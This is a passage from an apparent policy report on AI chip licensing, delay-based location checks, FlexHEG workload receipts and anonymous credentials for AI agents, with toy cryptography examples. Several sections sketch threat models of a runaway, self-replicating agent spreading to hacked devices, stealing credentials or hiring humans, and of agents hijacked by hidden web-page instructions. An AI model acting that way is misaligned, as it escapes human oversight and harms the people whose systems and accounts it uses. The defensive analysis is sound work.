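| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

If a licence needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 signatories must refuse before the chips stop. Requiring all five signatures gives each signatory a veto. Requiring three of the five means that no single government can switch the chips off, and a thief who steals one key can't license a smuggled chip. But if three of the signatories are allies and act together, they can license the chips or stop them without the other two.

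The group must also control updates to the chip's firmware. Otherwise the maker could install a version that accepts its own signature alone.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A licence says nothing about where the chip is, unless the licensor demands evidence of its location before renewing. Signal delay can supply this evidence. A *landmark server*, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip is near. Its greatest possible distance is

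distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server. But an owner who wanted to cheat might use radio links, whose signals travel at almost the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. A cautious verifier would therefore conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

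Suppose the server is in Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there. A smuggler could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place, but this would work only if the smuggler had extracted the chip's key. Without the key, the computer would have to forward the random number to China and wait for the signed reply, which would take at least 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

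The method is much weaker near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out. A chip that really is in Hanoi could easily miss that limit, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to its apparent distance by fibre. A slow reply can mean that the chip is far away or just that the network is busy, so the check can show that an owner has complied but can't prove a violation.

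Several servers can narrow down the chip's location. If two servers 1,600 km apart each find that the chip is within 1,000 km, it must be in the area where the two circles overlap, which is 400 km wide and 1,200 km long. The accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the check could distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not from one just across the strait in Malaysia, about a kilometre away at the closest point.

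This imprecision helps privacy. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. The verifier could receive only a yes or no, without learning the city, the building or the owner's customers. However, whoever runs the server sees the exact delay and the reply's internet address, which may be enough to identify the data centre.

GPS would be far more precise than a delay check, but owners can fake it more easily, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS judged a software-only delay check feasible and relatively cheap, and suggested combining it with a registry of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that such a check would let honest owners show that their chips have not gone to a banned buyer, which could reduce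 their paperwork.

### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They judged each method by whether its results can be verified, how accurate and secure it is, and how easily a regulator can repeat it. Delay checks and physical inspections came out best. Delay checks were more robust than inventory software, inspections by video or mail, and other electronic ways of finding a chip. They also cost less than physical inspections in the long term and scale better to large numbers of chips.

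CSET recommends using delay checks to produce leads and inspectors to follow them up. This makes sense because a slow reply can have an innocent explanation. A chip that never replies may be in China, but it may also be broken or in a warehouse, so somebody has to go and look. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so the agency would benefit from knowing where to look first.

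The cost would be "feasible but non-trivial", and the checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But Feldgoise and colleagues also think the method's shortcomings limit its net value and have received too little attention. One shortcoming that matters particularly for AI rules is that a location check cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every check would correctly show that the chips are outside China.

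CSET advises regulators to let each company choose its method at first and to require a single method only after a period of testing, if at all. It also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. One body (BIS, the chip designers or a third party) would record where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. This register would reveal more than the delay checks, because a check might place a chip within 1,000 km of Singapore, while the register would contain its intended location.

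### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. Later versions are less specific. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed in July, allows delay checks but also accepts regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, or other mechanisms that the Secretary approves. An owner might therefore comply without any electronic tracking. The Congressional Budget Office, CBO (2026), expects the bill to require ten more employees at BIS and to cost the agency $12 million between 2026 and 2031, not including what the industry would spend.

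The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. Faisal says the measure would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

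The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

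Foster's account is therefore one side's memory of a private conversation, but what Nvidia did next makes it more believable. On 30 November the company announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, by Nvidia's count, and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that decline.

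The industry's claim of infeasibility now looks hard to defend, at least for recent chips and willing customers. A better objection is that no outsider has published a test of the software against people trying to defeat it, as smugglers would. Voltgrid News also reports that the software relies on signed statements that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and that well-funded adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

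Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. To tell which, a verifier needs evidence about what the chip is doing and for whom.

### FlexHEG and workload receipts

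*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could check a chip's licence and location and also provide evidence about its work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the study. In the FlexHEG design, each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip, the *guarantee processor*. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can inspect the data and sign a short statement about them as evidence of the computation.

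Suppose 4,000 chips train a model together. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and sends the others a signed, encrypted total. One processor adds up the totals and issues a signed receipt stating that the model, identified by a cryptographic commitment, used fewer than 10^25 operations. The verifier checks the signature without learning the exact total, the data or the code. The receipt would also have to cover the run's starting weights, because otherwise the owner could do most of the training on other chips and only the last part on these.

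The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. It could stop a large training run that has no licence, or block the chip when no landmark server is near enough. It could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only approved FlexHEG chips could decrypt them. This would hinder self-replication, because a model that copied its encrypted weights to a computer without an approved chip could not run there. Encryption would not help with open models, because their weights are already public.

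Confidential GPUs can sign statements too, but their makers don't promise protection against an owner with laboratory equipment. FlexHEG's enclosure is supposed to withstand attacks even by a state. If its sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including the key that signs the receipts. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The sensors work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

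The chip's owner, a government or a group of states could set the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states might have to approve certain steps, such as a large new training run. This would be less drastic than a veto over everything the chip does. However, the design may also block any chip that hasn't installed new firmware for, say, three months, so whoever signs the updates would have the same power as a licensor.

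Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, but they give several caveats:

- Engineers still have to solve several technical problems, and early versions may be less secure and support only simple rules.
- All parties must be able to inspect the design and monitor the supply chain, or they won't trust the processors.
- FlexHEG could govern only AI at the frontier.
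- Showing that nobody trained a model to do badly on a safety test is very difficult without giving up privacy.
- If a military system contains a FlexHEG chip, its owner might replace the chip in a war.

Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. All of the AI chip's traffic has to pass through it, and nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip down. He also thinks absolute protection is too strict a standard, and that it would be enough if inspectors could tell afterwards that somebody had tampered with the device. A device that meets this weaker standard is easier to build, but someone has to visit the chips to check them.

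### What each check discloses

| | Licence check | Delay-based location check | Workload receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | Which chip needs a licence and, if the allowance counts operations, roughly how much it has computed | That the chip is within a certain distance of a server | One fact about a job, such as a total below 10^25 operations |
| What can stay hidden | Location, weights, data and code | Exact site, workload and users | Exact total, weights, data and code |
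| What remains unknown | What the chip did with its allowance | Who uses the chip, and for what | What other chips did |

A series of licence or location checks can reveal a lot, even if each check reveals little. Suppose each licence allows a fixed amount of computing, and a company's 10,000 chips start needing new licences every three months instead of every six. The licensor can infer that the company has doubled its computing, perhaps because it has started a large training run, which would be valuable information to a competitor. Licences that expire on a fixed date wouldn't reveal this, provided that the chip has a clock its owner can't change.

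A receipt can cover thousands of chips together, so it need not reveal how heavily any one of them was used. But to check a licence or a location, the verifier needs to know which chip is responding. Otherwise, an owner could use one legitimate chip to respond for ten smuggled ones. An office that received all these records under the same serial numbers could reconstruct where each chip had been and how heavily it had been used. To prevent this, one body could issue the licences and another could run the landmark servers, with each passing on only a yes or a no.

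The amount of information revealed also depends on how often a chip has to prove something. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, and to have it checked before they could connect. An outside server that checked licences could record every connection, whereas an offline licence might need renewing only four times a year. CNAS would use operating licences mainly for the data-centre chips that export controls already cover, so owners of ordinary computers would not need one.

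## Can an AI agent be held accountable without identifying everyone who uses one?

When an AI agent opens a pizzeria's website, the pizzeria wants to know that somebody will answer for the agent if it floods the site with requests or orders 50 pizzas and doesn't pay. Knowing the licence or location of a chip doesn't provide that assurance. The pizzeria doesn't need to know who the responsible person is unless something like that happens. Attaching a name to every request would provide the assurance, but anyone who combined the records of many websites could then see what each person's agents had read and bought.

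Cryptography lets a website limit how many requests an agent makes, and block it if it misbehaves, without learning who owns it. Compensating a victim is harder, because somebody must be able to find out the owner's name, and everyone's privacy then depends on who has that power.

### Signing a token without seeing it

Suppose an organisation that knows a user, such as her bank, signs a token for her agent to show to websites. With an ordinary signature, the bank could recognise the token later and learn where she had used it. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum invented *blind signatures*, which prevent this. The toy RSA key from earlier, with public key (3, 33) and private key 7, shows how they work. The agent wants a signature on the number 4:

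1. The agent picks a secret random number, 2, and computes 2^3 = 8. It multiplies 4 by 8 and sends the result, 32, to the bank.
2. The bank signs 32 by computing 32^7 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 32 again.
3. The agent divides by its secret number and gets 16.

This is the same signature the bank would have produced by signing 4 directly, but the bank saw only 32. When a website later shows the bank the pair (4, 16), the bank can't tell which customer the token came from, because any number it signed could have been a disguised 4.

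A standard called Privacy Pass uses tokens like this, as Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains. (Cloudflare runs servers that protect and speed up other companies' websites.) Each token is a random string with a blind signature, and a website accepts it only if the signature is valid and nobody has used the string before. If the issuer gives each user 100 tokens an hour, nobody can average more than 100 requests an hour. But issuing 1,000 tokens takes about 500 kilobytes of traffic, and an agent can't safely show the same token to two websites, because they could compare tokens and link its visits. A website also can't cancel the remaining tokens of an agent that misbehaves.

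### Proving one signed fact

A credential can contain several facts, such as the holder's name, an expiry date and a spending limit. In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a system that lets a holder prove facts from a credential without making its uses linkable to each other. BBS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, do this more compactly. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a specification for them.

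In BBS, the issuer writes each fact as a number m and combines them all into one value,

B = g × h₁^m₁ × h₂^m₂ × h₃^m₃,

where g and the h's are public. The signature is B^(1/(x + e)), where x is the issuer's private key and e is a random number. Before each use, the holder raises the signature to a new random power, so two uses have no visible number in common. The holder then reveals one fact and proves that it knows the others.

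Such proofs build on a method by Claus Schnorr. Suppose the hidden fact is 7 and everyone can see 2^7, which leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 23:

1. The holder picks a random number, 3, and sends 2^3 = 8.
2. The website replies with a random challenge, 4.
3. The holder computes 3 + 4 × 7 = 31. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 9.
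4. The website checks that 2^9 and 8 × 13^4 leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 6.

The random 3 hides the 7, because any possible secret could give the answer 9 with some choice of random number. To answer correctly, someone who didn't know the secret would have to guess the challenge in advance, which is easy with numbers this small but practically impossible with the large numbers used in practice.

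### Pseudonyms and request limits

If the credential contains a secret number, the agent can also use it to create a different pseudonym for each website. It hashes the secret together with the website's name and the current month, and proves in zero knowledge that the secret it hashed is the one in its credential. The pizzeria sees the same pseudonym all month, so it can stop one person from claiming a new-customer discount ten times. A bookshop sees an unrelated pseudonym, and the shops can't link the two pseudonyms. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) uses such a value to stop a bot from signing up twice with the same website in the same period. The issuer must not know the secret, or it could compute the pseudonyms too.

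Adding a counter lets a website limit how many requests an anonymous agent makes. If the website allows three requests a day, the agent hashes the secret, the website's name and the date together with 1 for the first request, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. The website can't link the three resulting hashes, but a fourth request would have to repeat one of them. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) work similarly. *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts* lists ARC as a working-group draft from March 2026.

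Cloudflare measured the server time needed for ARC credentials and for a fast type of single-use token. Issuing one ARC credential for 1,000 requests took 1.35 milliseconds, while issuing 1,000 tokens took 99. But checking each request took 0.74 milliseconds with ARC and 0.06 with tokens, so the total for 1,000 requests was about 741 milliseconds with ARC and 156 with tokens. Both totals are tiny compared with the computation needed to run the agent.

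A related design, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), keeps a hidden balance in the credential. With each request, the agent proves that the balance is high enough, and the website returns a new credential with a lower balance without learning the balance itself. If 12 credits would remain, the agent proves that this number isn't negative by showing that it can be written with four binary digits (8 + 4 + 0 + 0), without revealing the digits. The website can deduct more credits for suspicious requests or refuse to return a credential. However, the agent must wait for each new credential before making its next request, whereas ARC allows many requests at once.

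### One purchase, from start to finish

Engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare have combined these tools in a proposal for the web. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, describe how one organisation can vouch for a user to websites that have never dealt with her. Suppose Ana asks her agent to order a pizza:

1. Ana's bank gives her software an *endorsement*, a signed object that shows she is a customer. It gives each customer only a few, because endorsements are useful only if they are scarce.
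2. The agent visits the pizzeria's website and proves that it has an endorsement from one of 20 organisations the pizzeria trusts, without revealing which one. The website gives it a credential worth 50 requests.
3. The agent reads the menu, and each request lowers the hidden balance.
4. The agent places the order, pays and gives Ana's address.

| | The bank learns | The pizzeria learns | The agent's operator learns |
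|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | That Ana received one | Nothing | That Ana received one, if the operator stores it |
| First visit | Nothing | That one of 20 organisations vouches for the visitor | Which website Ana's agent is visiting |
| Reading the menu | Nothing | Which pages the visitor requests, and that the balance is sufficient | Everything the agent reads |
| Purchase | The payment, if Ana uses her account there | The order, the address and the payment details | The order, the address and the payment details |

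The operator, the AI company that runs the agent, learns the most. Anonymous credentials protect Ana's privacy from websites and issuers, but to hide her activity from the operator, she would have to run the agent on her own computer or inside protected hardware. If she orders a pizza for delivery, the pizzeria still learns her address. The credentials help most on the many websites that an agent visits without buying anything.

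These credentials still don't hide everything. The website sees an internet address. If the agent uses a new credential as soon as it receives it, the timing can link the credential's issue to its use. If the website trusts only one organisation, it also knows which organisation issued the visitor's credential.

MoLE provides limited accountability. If Ana's agent misbehaves, the website lowers her credential's balance, so she bears the consequences without revealing her name. The credential doesn't show whether Ana or her agent made a request. Alternatively, Mozilla (2026) suggests that an operator could vouch for its own agents, and websites could then decide how to treat them.

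### Naming the person responsible

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that links it to an accountable party (summarised in *Provable Authority*, 2026). A website can use the identifier to recognise which agent it is dealing with, but someone must still show that the user gave the agent permission to act.

*Authenticated delegation*, proposed by South and colleagues in 2025, supplies that evidence. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), it also translates permissions written in ordinary language into auditable access rules. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example in which Alice signs a credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates, after which the permission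 expires automatically. The credential contains Alice's identifier, so a trading partner knows whose agent it is dealing with.

When agents delegate to other agents, one agent that can't be verified makes the checks on every agent after it unreliable. An agent can also misbehave after passing a permission check. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that hidden instructions in a web page can hijack it. The paper proposes also signing agents' outputs, so that investigators can later establish who released each output and who authorised each step.

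In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials*, which let people show a online service that they are human without giving their names. An issuer gives each real person one credential, which the person uses under a different pseudonym at each service. Someone with a thousand agents could therefore open only one account per website. South discusses using these credentials to show that a human is behind an agent's actions. They limit mass abuse, but they don't identify anyone a victim could sue for compensation.

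### What exists in 2026

OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business already sign agents' requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a scheme, now being standardised, in which each request carries a signature and the web address where the agent's operator publishes its public key.

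These signatures identify the platform, not the user. A valid signature shows that whoever controls the web address endorses the key, but not that they are honest or that the user authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can set up a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the scheme for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

Payment companies need to know more about an agent and its user than anonymous schemes reveal. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates that tie a user's permission to a particular transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. Anonymous schemes are widely used only for simpler tasks. Privacy Pass, for example, handles billions of tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses.

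| Scheme | Whom the website can identify | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent requests | The agent's operator | In use; IETF working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Privacy Pass | Nobody | In use; published standard |
| ARC | Nobody | IETF working-group draft, March 2026 |
| MoLE | Nobody | Individual draft, July 2026 |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | The organisation that vouches for the bot | Individual draft, July 2026 |

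According to Rescorla and Barnes, a website that accepts anonymous agents can limit requests and set conditions, for example that the bot's operator must be a non-profit. But it can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what a particular bot has done. Cloudflare describes a similar trade-off, in which a system can have two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. The company says it knows of no widely deployed system that makes the same party both anonymous and accountable.

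### Cutting off an agent

A website can't revoke an ARC credential, so a malicious agent can keep sending requests until it reaches its limit. With ACT, the website can refuse to return a new credential, but it may have to decide based on a single request. Cloudflare suggests lowering the balance faster for suspicious behavior instead, so that an innocent user doesn't lose access because of one odd request.

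Revoking permission is more complicated when several people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, in which an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent permission remains valid. For example, if two departments of a company independently authorize the same travel-booking agent and one withdraws its permission, the agent keeps its access while the other's permission remains valid.

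### Opening an identity after harm

Lowering an agent's request limit does not help someone who has lost $10,000 to its fraud. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability for fraud or a broken contract requires a reliable way to trace the agent to a specific legal person. Even complete monitoring of an anonymous agent's actions may not identify a defendant.

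They describe a national system in China that they helped to build, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. Two agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and its owner:

1. The Ministry of Public Security checks the owner's identity, including their face. It gives the State Information Center a reference number for that person, but no name.
2. The State Information Center records the number alongside the agent's public key. It gives the agent a credential showing that a verified person owns it.
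3. The agent uses this credential at websites that ask for it, and they keep a record.
4. After harm, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match it to a name.

Websites never learn the person's name, and a thief who steals one agency's database gets only half of the link to it. But both agencies belong to the same state, and no technical safeguard stops an improper order to unmask someone. The system doesn't tell people when they have been unmasked. Each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check for abuse.

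The agents are also less anonymous than Ana's. Each has a public identifier that is the same everywhere, so websites can combine their records of what it did. If it books one household's appointments, the records may reveal its owner. The State Information Center can link all of a person's agents and block them at the request of authorised government agencies. He and colleagues say it isn't settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

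Cryptography can make it harder to unmask an agent's owner improperly. The agent attaches its owner's encrypted name and proves in zero knowledge that this is the name in its credential. Several parties each hold a share of the decryption key. For example, if the key is 7, someone could draw the line 7 + 2x and give three parties its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 11 and 13. Any two parties can reconstruct the line and find the key, which is its value at x = 0, but one value alone would fit any key. In a real system, each party would use its share to do part of the decryption, so nobody would ever have the whole key.

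He and colleagues concede that this protects better against abuse than their own design, but it would have required them to rebuild the ministry's existing identity service, which their system uses. They also note that the state would probably choose the parties, so the parties' independence would again depend on institutions rather than mathematics. A court, a data-protection authority and a consumer organisation would be a safer combination than three ministries. But if two of the three lost their shares, nobody could trace the person behind even a serious crime.

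Either way, tracing requires websites to keep records that somebody can open later. A new law that allowed unmasking for minor offences could also expose years of old records. MoLE avoids this because its credentials contain nothing to open, but that also means a victim can't use them to find the person responsible.

A sensible compromise is to ask for a traceable identity only when an action could have legal consequences. Ana's agent can read a menu with only a request limit, and it can order a pizza she has paid for in advance without a traceable identity. If it signs a contract or borrows money, the other party has a good reason to want a name it can obtain through a court.

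### Stolen, lent and bought credentials

All of these schemes verify a credential, but the person using it may not be its owner. Theft is a particular risk with agents because they read untrusted web pages that can hijack them. One defence is to keep the credential away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which a separate program holds the credential, checks each of the agent's requests against the user's permissions, and carries out those that are allowed. A hijacked agent can't copy the credential, but it can still misuse the permissions it has.

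With ACT, the owner of a stolen credential may also notice the theft. Each use replaces the credential with a new one, so the owner's copy stops working after the thief's first request, although this could look like an ordinary fault. The website can't tell the thief from the owner, because the credential hides who is using it.

Lending is harder to prevent. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya tied a person's credentials together, so that anyone who lent one had to lend them all. That may deter people from lending to strangers, but users of agents hand their credentials to software on purpose. Rescorla and Barnes add that two bots visiting different websites can exceed their limits by sharing credentials, since each uses an allowance that the other doesn't need.

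Some people will sell their credentials. He et al. expect a black market because every system of real-name registration has produced one. In their system, a person who passes the face check once can register any number of agents, so one bribed or desperate person could supply credentials for a whole fleet.

Request limits make large-scale abuse more expensive. Suppose a credential costs $5 on the black market and allows 200 requests a day. An attacker making a million requests a day needs 5,000 credentials, which cost $25,000, and has to replace them as websites cut them off. But an attacker planning a single $10,000 fraud needs only one credential.

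An agent could also pay a person to act for it. The person would open an account with their own credential, pass any face check and follow the agent's instructions, perhaps without knowing that they came from an AI. Every cryptographic check would pass because a real person had consented. If harm followed, a court could trace the account to that person, who might have no money and not know who ran the agent. The risk of liability would deter some people, but the agent would need only one person to agree.

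### Refusing agents without credentials

Websites could turn away any agent without a credential, but they would first have to recognise it as an agent. That is fairly easy when requests come from a large AI company's data centre. A runaway copy on a hacked TV box would use a household's internet connection, and its requests might look like the residents' own. Mozilla notes that bots now solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, faster and more reliably than humans.

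A website could therefore keep out such a copy only by demanding credentials from its human visitors too. Anyone without a bank account, a phone contract or a recent device might lose access. Mozilla's proposal avoids this by letting visitors without an endorsement solve a CAPTCHA or create an account instead, but many agents could get in the same way.

Some alternatives are worse for privacy or choice. Apple's version of Privacy Pass relies on the device to confirm that it is running approved software, which Mozilla says would tie web access to a few hardware makers. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes another option, a Cloudflare tool that tracks a visitor's behavior over a whole session to find sophisticated bots. By Cloudflare's count, bots of all kinds now make about 57% of web requests. However, Cloudflare warns that once websites can check anonymous proofs, they may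 demand proof of more and more facts.

Refusal would do little to stop a copy that only needs to keep running. A self-replicating agent can spread between vulnerable machines without buying anything, and it might find the owner's credentials on a hacked laptop. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly finds that controls run by commercial AI platforms lose their effect when people run open models on their own machines.

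A credential check makes more sense at the few points where a runaway copy of an agent would become more powerful, such as renting chips or opening a payment account. A copy that couldn't pass the check would have to steal a credential or find a human to help it, and either would give investigators a lead.

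## Would these tools prevent mass surveillance?

These tools can keep a single check from revealing more than it has to, but they can't limit how many checks people face. They hide only the data inside a proof, not the internet address the proof was sent from, the payment that went with it or the issuer's own files.

Rules for AI agents and compute are too new to show how well promises of privacy will be kept. Identity checks on people provide better evidence. The EU has promised a digital wallet whose users nobody can track, and many governments now require websites to check visitors' ages. Cryptographers knew how to protect privacy in both cases, but the versions planned or released so far have mostly left out their methods.

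### What surrounds the proof

Suppose Ana, whose agent ordered the pizza, proves to an online forum that she is over 18. The proof reveals only that fact, but the forum also sees her internet address and details of her device. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, pointed out in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs don't hide this information. If she pays for membership, her card company also has her name and the time of the payment.

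Other organisations can keep logs too. *TechDispatch #3/2025* (EDPS, 2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that if a website asks whoever keeps the list of cancelled credentials whether a credential is still valid, the list keeper learns which website the holder is visiting and when. If an issuer hands out ten credentials a minute and a website knows that a visitor's credential is less than a minute old, the timing alone narrows the visitor down to about ten people.

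The name of the issuer is another clue. A website normally needs it to check the signature, but it can reveal the holder's citizenship, university or phone maker, according to Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*. Suppose the forum has two million users, spread across the EU in proportion to population:

| What the forum learns about a visitor | Share of users who fit | Users left |
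|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | 2,000,000 |
| Is over 18 | 4 in 5 | 1,600,000 |
| Has a credential from Luxembourg | 1 in 660 | About 2,400 |
| Is a university student | 1 in 100 | 24 |
| Uses a particular mobile network | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| Is usually online between 2 and 4 a.m. | 1 in 8 | 1 |

Each fact alone fits at least 3,000 users, but if the facts are independent, all five together single out one person. The forum got three of the facts from credentials and the other two from the connection, without any cryptography failing.

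Large-scale computing has even fewer users among whom one can stay anonymous. If a country has licensed three companies to train large models, a proof that hides which of them did a particular run still leaves only three candidates. A company that didn't do the run can rule itself out, which leaves it with two.

Cryptography can at least hide the issuer, as it did when Ana's agent visited the pizzeria. Flamini and colleagues' method supports up to 64 issuers, enough for the EU's 27 member states, with a proof under 5 kilobytes. For thousands of issuers, such as universities, they have a version with a constant-size proof, but someone trustworthy has to certify the list of issuers.

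### The EU identity wallet

A 2024 EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, an app for official credentials, by the end of 2026. It also bars the wallet's technical framework from letting issuers or anyone else obtain data for tracking or linking what users do, unless the user agrees.

The design doesn't achieve this because its salted hashes and ordinary signature are unique to each credential, as with the credential shown at two bars in the first section. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes how an issuer could store these values for every over-18 credential it hands out. If a website sent the issuer the values it received, the issuer could look up each visitor's name.

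One remedy is to give each user a batch of single-use credentials, so that no two websites see the same values. A person who proves her age 20 times a day would need about 1,800 credentials every three months, which Flamini and colleagues call costly. The remedy also fails if the issuer and the website compare records, because the issuer has seen every credential in the batch.

In *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF*, a group of cryptographers told the wallet's designers that they saw no way to patch the design to meet the law's privacy requirements and that the wallet needed a larger redesign. They recommended anonymous credentials, which let an agent prove a fact without making its visits linkable.

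The European Commission has so far not adopted them. According to the EDPS, the Commission's reported reasons are that the technology is immature, lacks standards and doesn't suit current phones. The objection about phones had some merit. If a credential isn't tied to a device, its owner can copy it for many other people, and unlinkability hides the copying. Phones have secure chips that could prevent this, but the chips support only ordinary signatures, which work badly with zero-knowledge proofs.

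By June 2026, Flamini and colleagues considered this problem solved. They estimate that a proof using a phone's existing chip takes 350 to 400 milliseconds and 1.5 to 300 kilobytes, depending on the method. They helped develop some of these methods, but others report similar progress. Microsoft's *Vega* describes a system that proves facts from government credentials in under 100 milliseconds on an ordinary device. Standards are still unfinished. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) finds that wallet projects around the world have the same weakness because they too rely on ordinary signatures.

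The technical rules also changed what the law had promised. The Commission and the member states write these rules after parliament has passed the law. epicenter.works' *Five problems the Commission must fix in the EU Wallet*, from a digital-rights group that has followed the project for more than four years, lists changes in the drafts from early 2026:

- The law says the wallet must prevent tracking, but a draft on cancelling credentials speaks only of "hindering" it.
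- Companies must register which data they need, but the certificates that let a wallet check this became optional. A company could register in a country that doesn't issue them and ask users anywhere in the EU for more.
- Every wallet would have to contain a photo of its owner's face.
- The right to use a pseudonym would apply only to logging in, so a website could ask for a real name afterwards.

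The group campaigns against these changes, so its account is not neutral, but EDPS also raises the problem of excessive requests. EDPS says the wallet will let users report such requests to a data protection authority. It would still have preferred to delay the project until the wallet fully protected privacy, or at least to design the wallet so that anonymous credentials can be added easily. In September 2026, three months before the deadline, digital-rights groups were still warning that the safeguards weren't ready, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

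### Age checks in 2025 and 2026

Age checks should suit zero-knowledge proofs well, since the website needs only a yes or a no. They are also spreading fast. More than half of US states have passed laws that require them, according to EFF (2026), and Britain and Australia have their own. The proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission published in September 2026, would restrict social media accounts for children under 15. It also covers games and AI chatbots, as Levinzon (2026), in *The EU KIDS Act Could Put Young Gamers' Privacy at Risk*, explains. (Levinzon co-founded a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to avoid such checks.)

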